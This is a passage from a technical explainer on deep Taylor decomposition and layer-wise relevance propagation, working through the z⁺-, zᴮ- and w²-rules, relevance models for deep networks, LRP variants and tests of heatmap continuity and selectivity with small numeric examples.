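**The z⁺-rule** is for non-negative inputs. One could look for the nearest root without negative coordinates, but that means solving an optimisation problem for every neuron. Montavon and colleagues instead fix a direction that is certain to reach a permitted root, even if a nearer one exists. They move the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leave all the others where they are, so vᵢ = xᵢ where wᵢⱼ is positive and vᵢ = 0 elsewhere. By the end of this path only the inputs with negative weights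 remain, the bias does not help either, and the neuron is off. Somewhere along the path it must have crossed the boundary. Writing wᵢⱼ⁺ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ′ xᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ.

In the example, v is (3, 0), the root is (1, 2), and the relevances are (4, 0). The rule assigns the second input zero relevance, even though that input lowered the output from 6 to 4.

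The z⁺-rule was already part of LRP. It belongs to a family of rules that multiply the excitatory contributions by α and the inhibitory ones by β, with α − β = 1, and it is the case where α = 1 and β = 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, the same neuron's inputs would get (8, −4). The Taylor expansion gave a reason to prefer α = 1 and β = 0, at least for people who accept positivity.

**The zᴮ-rule** is for inputs confined to a range, such as pixels. Each input lies between a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value hᵢ, with lᵢ ≤ 0 ≤ hᵢ. The search heads for the corner of the permitted box that suits the neuron least. There, inputs with positive weights have their lowest value and inputs with negative weights their highest. No product of weight and input is positive at that corner, so again the neuron is off and the path contains a root. With wᵢⱼ⁻ for the negative part of the weight, the rule is

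Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ qᵢ′ⱼ) · Rⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻.

If both inputs of the example lie between 0 and 4, the corner is (0, 4) and the direction is (3, 2) − (0, 4) = (3, −2). The sum Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ is 6 + 2 = 8, the root is (1.5, 3), and the relevances are (3, 1).

The second input now gets positive relevance because it is 2 when it could have been 4, which would have lowered the output further. For the same reason, a pixel with the value zero can receive relevance, which it never does under gradient × input. For example, at (3, 0) the neuron outputs 6, and the rule assigns 3.6 to the first input and 2.4 to the second. But the relevances depend on the range of allowed inputs. If the inputs could go up to 10, the relevances at (3, 2) would be about (1.7, 2.3), so the second input would get more than the first even though the network and the image were the same.

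| Rule | Inputs it is for | Direction v | Root | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | any range that includes zero | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (6, −2) |
| w²-rule | all real numbers | (2, −1) | (1.4, 2.8) | (3.2, 0.8) |
| z⁺-rule | non-negative | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 0) |
| zᴮ-rule | 0 to 4 | (3, −2) | (1.5, 3) | (3, 1) |

All four answers add up to 4, and all four expansions are exact. All four roots also lie inside the square from 0 to 4, so restricting inputs to that square does not single out one root. Sixt and Landgraf make this point in general. However, only some of the rules keep the root inside the square for every input in it. At (4, 4), where the output is also 4, the w²-rule uses the root (2.4, 4.8), which is outside the square, while the zᴮ-rule uses (2, 4), which is inside it.

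Practitioners do not always use the rule that matches the input range. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents that play Atari games and applies the w²-rule to the first layer, although that layer's inputs are pixels. The software library Zennit includes all three rules, as WSquare, ZPlus and ZBox, and users choose among them.

### Why the rules are conservative and positive

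Each of the three rules gives input i the fraction qᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ qᵢ′ⱼ of the neuron's relevance, with a different q for each rule. The fractions add up to 1, and the hidden relevances add up to f, so the input relevances add up to f as well. For positivity it is enough that no q is negative:

- In the w²-rule, q is a squared weight.
- In the z⁺-rule, q is the product of a non-negative input and the positive part of a weight.
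- In the zᴮ-rule, q equals (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢⱼ⁺ + (xᵢ − hᵢ)wᵢⱼ⁻. In the first product neither factor is negative, and in the second neither is positive.

The remaining problem is division by zero, which occurs when q is zero for every input of a neuron. For the w²-rule, this means that all the weights are zero. For the other two rules, it means that no input contributes positively to the neuron's sum. The bias does not either, so the neuron is off and has no relevance to divide.

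That last step needs the condition on the biases. For example, the neuron max(0, 1 − x₁) outputs 0.5 at x₁ = 0.5, and all of this activity comes from its bias of +1. Its only weight is negative, so the z⁺-rule has no input to which it can pass the 0.5.

When a network has more than one hidden neuron, rules that keep relevances nonnegative can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. Take the earlier network with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and f = h₁ + h₂. At (3, 1), the hidden relevances are 4 and 2, and x₂ has no effect on the output because increasing it raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount. The z-rule, like gradient × input, gives (6, 0). The z⁺-rule gives (3, 1) from h₁ and (2, 0) from h₂, for a total of (5, 1). The zᴮ-rule with an input range of 0 to 4 gives (4, 2), and the w²-rule gives (3, 3), which assigns half the output to x₂. The last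 three rules turn each neuron's negative contributions into zero or positive ones before summing over neurons, so effects that cancel in the output do not cancel in the relevances.

The w²-rule expands h₁ at (1, −1) and h₂ at (2, 2), so it does not compare (3, 1) with a single reference input. In simple Taylor decomposition, a user can at least look at the root and judge whether it is a sensible picture of "the same image without the object". Under the w²-rule, a network with 400 hidden neurons has up to 400 roots per image, which need not resemble one another or any real image.

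In exchange, the method is fast, because the formulas have the roots built in and the program doesn't have to compute them. For the z⁺-rule, the program sets the negative weights to zero, multiplies the inputs by the remaining weights, and adds up the products for each neuron. It then divides each neuron's relevance by this total. For each input, it multiplies these quotients by the same weights, sums the results, and multiplies the sum by the input. For max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (3, 2), the relevance is 4 and the total is 6, so the quotient is 4/6. Multiplying it by the weights (2, 0) gives (4/3, 0), and multiplying that by the inputs gives (4, 0). A whole layer takes two matrix multiplications and some element-wise arithmetic.

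### Finding one digit beside another

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a network of this form. Each image was 28 × 56 pixels and showed two handwritten digits from the MNIST data set side by side. One digit in each pair was a distractor from 4 to 9, and the network had to detect whether the image contained a digit from 0 to 3. The pixel values ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and these were the limits for the zᴮ-rule.

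The network had 400 hidden neurons, and training kept their biases at or below zero. It learned to output 100 for images that contained a digit to detect and 0 for the others. The task was treated as a regression so that all positive images would have about the same total relevance and negative images as little as possible, which makes the heatmaps comparable. Training ran for 300,000 steps on batches of 20 images, which included shifted copies of the digits.

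They compared four methods, using an approximate root for simple Taylor decomposition. To check conservation, they plotted the sum of pixel relevances against the output for many images. To check positivity, they counted how often each relevance value occurred. They judged completeness, meaning whether the heatmap covers the whole digit, by looking at examples.

| Method | Conservation | Positivity | Appearance of the heatmaps |
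|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | no | yes | patchy and incomplete, with considerable relevance on the empty border |
| Simple Taylor, nearest root | no, a large fraction is lost | mostly | selective, but not quite complete |
| Deep Taylor, w²-rule | yes | yes | similar to nearest root, but blurred and not fully aligned with the digit |
| Deep Taylor, zᴮ-rule | yes | yes | blurred, but complete and well aligned |

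All four methods put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. The zᴮ-rule spread it over more pixels than the methods based on a nearest root and produced fewer extreme values.

The two columns on conservation and positivity are weaker evidence than they look. The algebra guarantees both properties for the deep Taylor rules, so the plots could only have exposed a programming error. Even the useless heatmap that spreads the output evenly would have passed both checks. The experiment includes pictures of the heatmaps but no scores for whether they highlight the right pixels, which is what matters. A score would have been easy to compute by adding up the share of relevance that falls on the distractor, whose position is known.

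The difference between the two deep Taylor rules is more informative, and their formulas explain it. Under the w²-rule, each hidden neuron always spreads its relevance in proportion to its squared weights, so a heatmap is a mixture of up to 400 fixed patterns. The image affects only how much each pattern contributes, so the heatmap is unlikely to follow the strokes of a particular digit closely. Under the zᴮ-rule, each neuron's pattern also depends on the pixel values. A white pixel gets the most relevance from neurons with a positive weight there, and a black pixel from neurons with a negative weight.

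The supplement to the 2015 paper also compares the heatmaps with those of LRP. With α = 2 and β = 1, a setting that worked well on one large image classifier, LRP produced a large amount of negative relevance on the digits. Deep Taylor decomposition has no settings to tune, and its heatmaps looked alike across all the networks tested. But Montavon and colleagues conceded that LRP's heatmaps were sharper and tended to leave irrelevant parts of the image almost empty, and they left explaining this to future work.

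### Choosing the direction from the data

The three rules set the search direction according to which inputs are possible. Kindermans and colleagues argued in 2016 that it should instead depend on how the data were generated. Measurements usually mix a signal, which carries the information the neuron is meant to detect, with distractors, which vary for other reasons. A neuron's weights must both detect the signal and cancel the distractors, so the weight vector need not point in the direction of the signal. Researchers who analyse brain recordings with linear models already knew this problem well.

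Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, illustrate the point with two inputs generated as

x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1),

where y is the quantity to recover and ε is random. The signal appears only in the first input, and the distractor appears equally in both. The weights (1, −1) recover y perfectly, because the subtraction removes the distractor. If y = 1 and ε = 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. The signal part of the input is (1, 0), so the correct attribution is presumably (1, 0) as well. The z-rule gives (3, −2), because it treats the whole input as signal. The w²-rule gives (0.5, 0.5), because it assumes that the signal lies along the weights.

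The distractor part of the input, (2, 2), is a root of the neuron because the neuron's weights cancel it. Expanding there gives exactly (1, 0). On this view, choosing a root means guessing what the input would look like without the signal, which is close to the original idea of a photograph with the building removed.

The z⁺-rule also gives (1, 0), but only because the signal is confined to the input with the positive weight. If the signal instead appears in both inputs, along (2, 1), the same weights still recover y, and the attribution becomes (2, −1). No rule that forbids negative attributions can return this result, so the argument counts against the positivity requirement as well as against particular choices of root.

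The signal's direction has to be estimated from data because it can't be read from the weights. Kindermans and colleagues estimate it from the covariance between each input and the neuron's output across many examples, and use the result as the search direction. In the example, this recovers (1, 0), provided y and ε are uncorrelated. They call the method PatternAttribution and adapt the estimate for ReLU neurons, which output zero for part of the data.

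The evidence from real images is less clear than the example. In the 2016 experiment, Kindermans and colleagues tested the z-rule on a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons. It gave crisp heatmaps for clean images but poor ones when they added noise. A rule with learned directions worked better with noise, but it often assigned more importance to the black area next to a digit than to the digit itself. Nobody could check whether this was correct, though it may be, since a stroke in the gap at the top of a 4 would turn it into a 9.

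In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues measured how well they could still predict a neuron's output after subtracting the estimated signal from its input. A good estimate should leave little information about the output. Across the neurons of the image classifier VGG-16, learned directions left less than the weight vector did. The comparison somewhat favours the learned directions, because Kindermans and colleagues had derived them by optimising this same measure. Still, the result suggests that the weight vector, and therefore the w²-rule, is a poor guide to what a neuron in a trained network detects.

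## Extending deep Taylor decomposition to many layers, 2015 to 2019

### Relevance in the middle of a network

In a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its hidden neurons' activations, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation. This relevance is easy to expand because the activation is a simple, known function of the inputs. In a deeper network, relevance equals activation only in the last hidden layer. A neuron in a lower layer receives its relevance from the neurons above it, in an amount that depends on how relevant those neurons are and how many other neurons share their relevance.

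As Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, the activations in the layer below still determine this amount, because the forward pass and the redistribution are both deterministic. But the function from the activations to this amount runs from that layer up to the output and back down. This makes it about as complicated as the network itself, so looking for its roots would bring back the problems of simple Taylor decomposition.

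Montavon and colleagues therefore replace this function with a relevance model, a simpler function that estimates a neuron's relevance from the activations in the layer below and has roots that are easy to find. The two models they propose have the same form as the one-layer network, which sums the outputs of ReLU neurons, so the w²-, z⁺- and zᴮ-rules also apply to them.

The models are for layers that come in pairs, a detection layer followed by a pooling layer. Detection neurons compute aⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ) from the activations aᵢ in the layer below. Each pooling neuron k combines the activations of a group of detection neurons into one activation aₖ, for instance by adding them up or taking the largest. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in an image, often have this structure.

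### A trained relevance model

The min-max model learns to predict the relevance Rₖ of a pooling neuron. It has its own detection units yⱼ:

yⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ aᵢvᵢⱼ + uⱼ), with uⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗvₗⱼ + eⱼ),

and its prediction is Σⱼ yⱼ. The weights v and the constants eⱼ come from training, and l runs over the detection neurons in the layer above.

The bias uⱼ lets the layers above influence the result. Suppose the activations below contribute 3 to a unit, and eⱼ is −4. If the relevances above contribute nothing, the bias is −4 and the unit stays off. If they contribute 3, the bias is −1 and the unit outputs 2. A pattern in the image thus counts as relevant only if it fits something to which the higher layers assigned relevance. The bias is never positive, as the propagation rules require.

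Training minimises the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and the relevance the pooling neuron received. The decomposition then sets each unit's relevance to yⱼ and applies one of the three rules with the learned weights. How closely the heatmap's values sum to the network's output depends on how well the model fits. The fitting problem is also not convex, so two training runs may produce different heatmaps for the same network and image.

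The larger drawback is the work of training another model for each neuron. Montavon and colleagues note that a big network may have taken weeks or months to train, and they argue that explaining it should not require this extra training.

### A relevance model without training

The training-free model starts from the assumption that the z⁺-rule has already explained the layer above. Pooling neuron k has then received

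Rₖ = Σₗ (aₖwₖₗ⁺ / Σₖ′ aₖ′wₖ′ₗ⁺) · Rₗ.

Every term contains aₖ, so it can move in front of the sum:

Rₖ = aₖ · dₖ, with dₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ⁺Rₗ / Σₖ′ aₖ′wₖ′ₗ⁺.

The factor dₖ is the relevance that neuron k receives per unit of its activation. It is large if the neuron has strong positive weights to relevant neurons that have few other active inputs.

The activation aₖ is in turn the sum of the detection activations times a pooling ratio cₖ. For sum-pooling the ratio is 1. For max-pooling over the activations 4 and 1, it is 4/5, because the maximum is 4 and the sum is 5. The relevance is therefore

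Rₖ = (Σⱼ aⱼ) · cₖ · dₖ.

The derivation is exact up to this point, and the formula gives the relevance that neuron k received. The model then approximates by holding cₖ and dₖ constant as the activations change, so that Rₖ varies in proportion to Σⱼ aⱼ. This affects the Taylor expansion, which depends on how Rₖ varies between the actual activations and the root.

Montavon and colleagues give a reason for each constant. The pooling ratio stays the same if all activations in the pool grow by the same factor or are swapped with each other. In a large pool, they argue, independent changes to single neurons are roughly equivalent to such a swap. aₖ affects dₖ most directly through the denominator, where aₖ is one term among many. Samek and colleagues argue similarly in their chapter that two nested sums dilute the dependence.

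These arguments describe typical behaviour in large networks and do not bound the error. In the max-pooling example, raising the smaller activation from 1 to 2 leaves the maximum at 4, but the model with a fixed ratio of 4/5 predicts a rise to 4.8. The argument about dₖ also leaves out the relevances Rₗ in its numerator, which depend on aₖ too. Critics later disputed whether these terms can be treated as constants.

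If they may, the rest is quick. The model is a one-layer network multiplied by a constant, and a constant factor changes neither the roots nor the fractions in which relevance divides. A pooling neuron passes relevance to its detection neurons in proportion to their activations,

Rⱼ = (aⱼ / Σⱼ′ aⱼ′) · Rₖ,

and each detection neuron divides what it receives in proportion to qᵢⱼ, as in the one-layer network.

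### Why every layer but the first uses the z⁺-rule

The argument can be repeated one layer further down only if the relevance Rᵢ is again an activation times something roughly constant. The z⁺-rule guarantees that the activation aᵢ is a factor of Rᵢ, because its qᵢⱼ is aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺. Under the w²-rule, qᵢⱼ is a squared weight, so a neuron with zero activation can receive nonzero relevance, which cannot equal zero times a constant. The zᴮ-rule has the same problem whenever its extra terms for the limits of the range are not zero.

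The z⁺-rule also suits the hidden layers because their activations are never negative. The first layer can use the zᴮ- or the w²-rule because the relevance it assigns to the inputs does not have to be propagated further.

### The algorithm

The whole method then takes one forward and one backward pass:

1. Run the network on the input and store the activations of every layer.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen class's output neuron to its score, and that of the other output neurons to zero.
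3. Go down through the layers. At a pooling layer, divide each neuron's relevance in proportion to the activations in its pool. At a detection layer, apply the z⁺-rule.
4. At the first layer, apply the zᴮ- or w²-rule, and add up the relevances of the three colour values at each pixel.

This is fast even for large networks. In their review, Samek and colleagues timed an LRP implementation that makes the same two passes with a mixture of rules. On the image classifier VGG-16, it produced about 204 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients with 25 evaluations per image and 2.4 for occlusion. One explanation took about three times as long as a forward pass.

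Adding a second hidden layer to the earlier two-neuron network gives an example small enough to do by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂), g₂ = max(0, h₁ − h₂), f = g₁ + g₂.

Each pool contains a single neuron, so the pooling ratios are 1. At the input (3, 1), the forward pass gives h = (4, 2), g = (6, 2) and f = 8. The backward pass starts by setting the relevance of g₁ and g₂ equal to their activations. It then applies the z⁺-rule to the upper layer and the zᴮ-rule to the lower layer, whose inputs lie between 0 and 4.

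| Neuron | Its relevance | Passed to the first neuron or input below | Passed to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| g₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| h₁ | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| h₂ | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs receive relevances of 5.5 and 2.5, which sum to 8. Gradient × input gives 6 and 2, because f equals 2x₁ + 2x₂ near this point.

The example is small enough to write out the function that the relevance model replaces. Near this input, g₁ passes h₁ back to the first hidden neuron, and g₂ passes back all of h₁ − h₂. The relevance of the first hidden neuron is their sum, 2h₁ − h₂, or x₁ + 3x₂. The model replaces it with 1.5 · h₁, or 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. Both expressions equal 6 at (3, 1), but their slopes differ. The decomposition expands at the origin here, so the model assigns 4.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂, while the true function would assign 3 to each. For the second hidden neuron, the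 model happens to be exact. With the true functions, the final relevances would have been (4, 4) instead of (5.5, 2.5).

A conservation check would not detect this error, because both results add up to 8. This network is too small to be a fair test, however, because the argument for the constants depends on sums over many neurons.

### Biases, pooling and normalisation

The derivation requires every bias to be zero or negative, but ordinary networks also have positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as one more neuron that can receive relevance, and add it to the denominator of the z⁺- or zᴮ-rule. For example, the neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 2) outputs 6 at (3, 2). Its positive contributions are 6 from the first input and 2 from the bias, so the z⁺-rule assigns 4.5 of the output to the first input and 1.5 to the bias. Relevance assigned to a bias never reaches the pixels,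 so the heatmap adds up to less than the output. The training-free method is therefore fully conservative only if no neuron has a positive bias, or if the relevance assigned to biases is included in the total.

For max-pooling, the proportional rule can assign relevance to neurons that did not affect the output. If two neurons have activations of 4 and 1, the second gets a fifth of the relevance, even though the maximum would still be 4 without it. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues describe a simpler scheme that assigns all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation. Average pooling needs no special treatment because it is a linear layer with equal positive weights.

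Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations. Montavon and colleagues pass the relevance back through these layers unchanged. Batch normalisation, a common type, shifts and scales each neuron's values by amounts that stay fixed after training. One can therefore merge it into the weights and biases of the neighbouring layer before computing relevances, without changing the network's output.

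### Two digits and two layers

Montavon and colleagues tried both relevance models on the two-digit task from their one-layer experiment, using a network with two pairs of layers. The first pair had 400 detection neurons, summed in groups of four into 100 pooling neurons. The second had another 400 detection neurons, which fed a single output. The researchers applied the z⁺-rule in the upper pair and the zᴮ-rule in the lower one, and trained the min-max model in parallel with the network.

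The older methods worked less well with the added depth. Sensitivity analysis put some relevance on the empty border and on the distractor. Simple Taylor decomposition left the background empty but marked parts of the distractor, and its relevances again added up to less than the output. Both versions of deep Taylor decomposition gave more complete heatmaps with less relevance on the distractor. Their relevances added up exactly to the output for the training-free model and nearly to it for the min-max model. Montavon and colleagues again judged the distractor only by eye, from twelve examples in the published version.

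The two relevance models produced heatmaps of similar quality, which Montavon and colleagues took as a sign that the training-free approximations hold in practice. This is some evidence, because the min-max model learned its weights from the actual relevances and did not assume that dₖ was constant. But only one layer of the network needed a relevance model, so the experiment could not show whether errors build up over many layers. The network also used sum-pooling, for which the pooling ratio is exactly 1, so the experiment did not test the assumption about cₖ.

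### CaffeNet and GoogLeNet

The second experiment used CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two large convolutional networks trained to recognise the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet challenge. Montavon and colleagues left the networks unchanged and applied the training-free method, with the zᴮ-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule in all others. The photographs came from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. Root searches for simple Taylor decomposition required too much computation for networks of this size, so sensitivity analysis was the only method available for comparison.

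The 2015 version shows heatmaps for eight photographs. They highlight a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches and the wheels of a motorcycle, and mostly leave out distracting structure such as the horizontal lines above the cat. In a picture of two frogs, they highlight both, whereas sensitivity analysis favours one. The method did worse on overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where it assigned much of the relevance to the surroundings.

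GoogLeNet's heatmaps were sharper than CaffeNet's. Montavon and colleagues connect this with GoogLeNet's higher accuracy and suggest that CaffeNet relies more on context. But CaffeNet's first layer moves its detectors across the image in steps of four pixels, while GoogLeNet's uses steps of two. These steps leave a pattern in the heatmaps, which is visible in their enlarged heatmap of a volcano. GoogLeNet's smaller steps could explain at least part of the difference in sharpness, even if both networks rely on the same information.

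All of this evidence is visual. The paper reports no score for the ImageNet heatmaps and refers readers to a separate study for measurements of similar propagation methods.

### LRP rules as choices of root

With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP's αβ-rule is the z⁺-rule, so above the first layer the training-free method computes what LRP already could. The method's new parts were its derivation and its rules for the first layer. LRP's setting of α = 2 and β = 1 suited CaffeNet but made GoogLeNet's heatmaps too sparse. Montavon and colleagues found LRP superior in some respects, including that it showed less of the grid pattern caused by the first layer's stride.

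Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) extended the derivation to more of LRP in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Three rules matter here. Each gives neuron j a fraction of the relevance of every neuron k above it, and each counts the bias as an extra input with activation 1:

- LRP-0 uses the fraction aⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ′ aⱼ′wⱼ′ₖ. It is the z-rule with the bias included.
- LRP-ε adds a small positive number ε to the denominator.
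- LRP-γ replaces every weight w by w + γw⁺, which makes positive weights count 1 + γ times as much as before.

All three rules have aⱼ as a factor, so by the same argument as for the z⁺-rule, they can be chained through any number of layers. Each also corresponds to a Taylor expansion at a particular point. For LRP-ε, the point is a scaled-down copy of the activations, δ · a, with δ = ε/(aₖ + ε). For LRP-0, it is the limit of that point as δ goes to zero. For LRP-γ, it is the nearest root on a line along which inputs with positive weights shrink 1 + γ times as fast as the others. The neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (3, 2), with output 4, illustrates where these points lie.

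| Rule | Expansion point | Output there | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (6, −2) |
| LRP-ε with ε = 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | (4.8, −1.6) |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (0.6, 1.2) | 0 | (4.8, −0.8) |
| LRP-γ as γ goes to infinity | (1, 2) | 0 | (4, 0) |

The last row is the z⁺-rule, so increasing γ gradually changes the rule from LRP-0, which treats positive and negative contributions alike, to one that ignores the negative ones.

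LRP-ε expands at a point where the neuron's output is still above zero, not at a root, so the relevance corresponding to that remaining output is lost. A neuron with activation aₖ passes on the share aₖ/(aₖ + ε) of its relevance. With ε = 1, a neuron with an activation of 4 still outputs 0.8 at the expansion point and passes on 80% of its relevance, while one with an activation of 0.1 passes on only 9%. Weakly active neurons therefore contribute little, and the heatmap becomes sparser.

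Sixt and Landgraf note that the origin is not always a valid root, which also complicates the reading of LRP-0 as an expansion at that point. For example, a neuron with a negative bias has zero gradient at the origin.

None of the expansion points in the table has a negative coordinate, so each is a possible set of ReLU activations. Samek and colleagues use this property in their chapter to justify the rules for hidden layers. They list the αβ-rule as outside the framework except when α = 1 and β = 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, this neuron's inputs get relevances of (8, −4), which would require an expansion at (−1, −2). That point is a root, but ReLU activations can't be negative.

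### LRP-0 and the gradient

LRP-0 is the rule that turns into gradient × input when every layer uses it, and the relevance model makes the reason easy to see. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. For an active neuron, the denominator of LRP-0 is the neuron's own sum, including the bias, and this is simply aₖ. It cancels against the aₖ in Rₖ and leaves

Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ, and therefore cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ,

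where k runs over the active neurons above. Backpropagation computes the derivatives of a ReLU network by the same formula, and both calculations start with the value 1 at the output. So cⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to aⱼ, and the relevance of an input is its value times its derivative.

Under LRP-0, the factors of h₁ and h₂ in the two-layer example are 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 − 1 = 0. Their relevances are 8 and 0, compared with 6 and 2 under the z⁺-rule. The inputs receive (6, 2), the same as under gradient × input. Within a linear region, these factors are constant because the gradient is constant. The relevance model's assumption is therefore safest for LRP-0, but LRP-0 has no advantage over gradient × input, which needs no layer-by-layer expansion.

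LRP-0 is also noisy in deep networks because the gradient is noisy. Samek and colleagues attribute this to LRP-0's expansion point, the origin, which is far from the data and may bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. They recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions such as the top layers, LRP-ε for the upper layers more generally, and LRP-γ or the z⁺-rule for the convolutional layers below. Others later adopted this combination to remedy faults of the z⁺-rule.

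For LRP-γ, the formula for the factors becomes

cⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) · (aₖ / Σⱼ′ aⱼ′(wⱼ′ₖ + γwⱼ′ₖ⁺)) · cₖ.

In backpropagation, a neuron's contribution to the gradient jumps from zero to its full weight when the neuron turns on. In LRP-γ, the fraction in the middle grows from zero as aₖ does, so the factors change gradually. In their review, Samek and colleagues compare this to averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, but LRP-γ needs only one backward pass. They also say the result can be read as a gradient biased towards positive values.

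## Tests of how the explanations behave, 2017 and 2018

### Continuity

In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues proposed a test for the sudden jumps that heatmaps can inherit from the gradient. They want an explanation method to be continuous, meaning that nearly equivalent inputs get nearly equivalent explanations, and they measure how far a method falls short by

max over x ≠ x′ of ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂.

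The numerator sums the absolute changes in the relevances, and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the inputs. If the relevances jump, the ratio has no upper limit, because inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together.

Their example is the function max(x₁, x₂) for non-negative inputs, which a small ReLU network can compute:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),

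f = max(0, ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃).

The gradient is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger, so gradient × input always assigns the whole output to the larger input. Deep Taylor decomposition divides the output between the inputs. At (1.01, 1), the hidden neurons h₁, h₂ and h₃ have activations of 0.01, 0 and 2.01, and the output is 1.01. Each hidden neuron receives half its activation as relevance, so the three receive 0.005, 0 and 1.005. Under the z⁺-rule, h₁ passes its 0.005 to x₁, and h₃ passes 0.505 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. In total, x₁ receives 0.51 and x₂ receives 0.50.

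| Method | Relevances at (1.01, 1) | Relevances at (1, 1.01) | Change divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 141 |
| Gradient × input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 |
| Deep Taylor, z⁺-rule | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1.4 |

The first two ratios grow without limit as the two points move closer together, but the ratio for deep Taylor decomposition never exceeds √2.

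The two methods behave differently because they use different root points. Gradient × input expands the whole function just off the origin, on the ray to the input. When the input crosses the line x₁ = x₂, the expansion point also crosses it, into a region where the function has a different slope. Deep Taylor decomposition expands h₃ at the origin, and the weights of h₃ are the same on both sides of the line. It expands h₁ at (1, 1), which is so close to the input that h₁ has almost no relevance to divide between the inputs.

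Continuity is a weak requirement. A heatmap that spreads the output evenly over all pixels is useless, but it is continuous whenever the network is. A continuous method can also give an odd answer. For non-negative inputs, the function x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) is again the maximum, and a network with two hidden neurons can compute it. The z⁺-rule then gives (0.01, 1) at (1.01, 1), so x₂ gets nearly all the credit although x₁ is larger. Gradient × input gives the same result for both networks because it depends only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues require every attribution method to give the same result for networks that compute the same function, and they call this property implementation invariance.

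Montavon and colleagues also tested the explanations on a trained network. They moved a handwritten 2 slowly from left to right and added up the relevances in each quarter of the image. The output for "2" changed smoothly, but the four sums fluctuated strongly under sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition. Under deep Taylor decomposition, the sums changed gradually. In the journal version of the tutorial, they used LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 instead of deep Taylor decomposition, with the same outcome.

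### Selectivity

The tutorial's other test measures what Montavon and colleagues call selectivity, which is whether the most relevant features have the strongest effect on the output. They use the usual deletion test, known as pixel-flipping, which removes the highest-scoring features first and tracks how fast the output falls.

Montavon and colleagues blacked out patches of 4 × 4 pixels in the inputs to their digit network and averaged the output curves over many images. The output fell faster when they removed patches in the order given by deep Taylor decomposition than in the order given by sensitivity analysis or simple Taylor decomposition. They report curves but no numerical scores. Samek and Müller (2017) give scores for a similar test in *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning*, where higher is better: 0.722 for LRP, 0.691 for sensitivity analysis and 0.523 for a random order.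 LRP's lead over sensitivity analysis is small compared with the lead of either method over the random order. They list no score for simple Taylor decomposition.

In the journal version, LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 did best. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to its negative relevances. Patches that count against the digit are removed last, so they keep lowering the output while the supporting patches disappear. A method that forbids negative relevance cannot rank a harmful patch below an irrelevant one, so this result is also evidence against the positivity requirement that the same group proposed.

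The test has its own reference point, the value that replaces a removed feature. For example, the neuron max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃) outputs 3 at (2, 2, 1). Gradient × input gives (4, 2, −3), so x₁ is set to zero first, and the output falls to 0. The w²-rule gives about (0.86, 0.21, 1.93), so x₃ is set to zero first, and the output rises to 6. The w²-rule gives x₃ a positive score because x₃ is below its value at the nearest root, about 1.64, but the test replaces it with zero.

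For a linear function, replacing xᵢ with bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is exactly the Taylor term for an expansion at b. Blackening patches therefore favours methods whose root is a black image. If zero stood for black, simple Taylor decomposition should have had this advantage, because its root is all zeros. It still did worse than deep Taylor decomposition, which makes the latter's result on the digits somewhat more convincing.

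### Shifting the input

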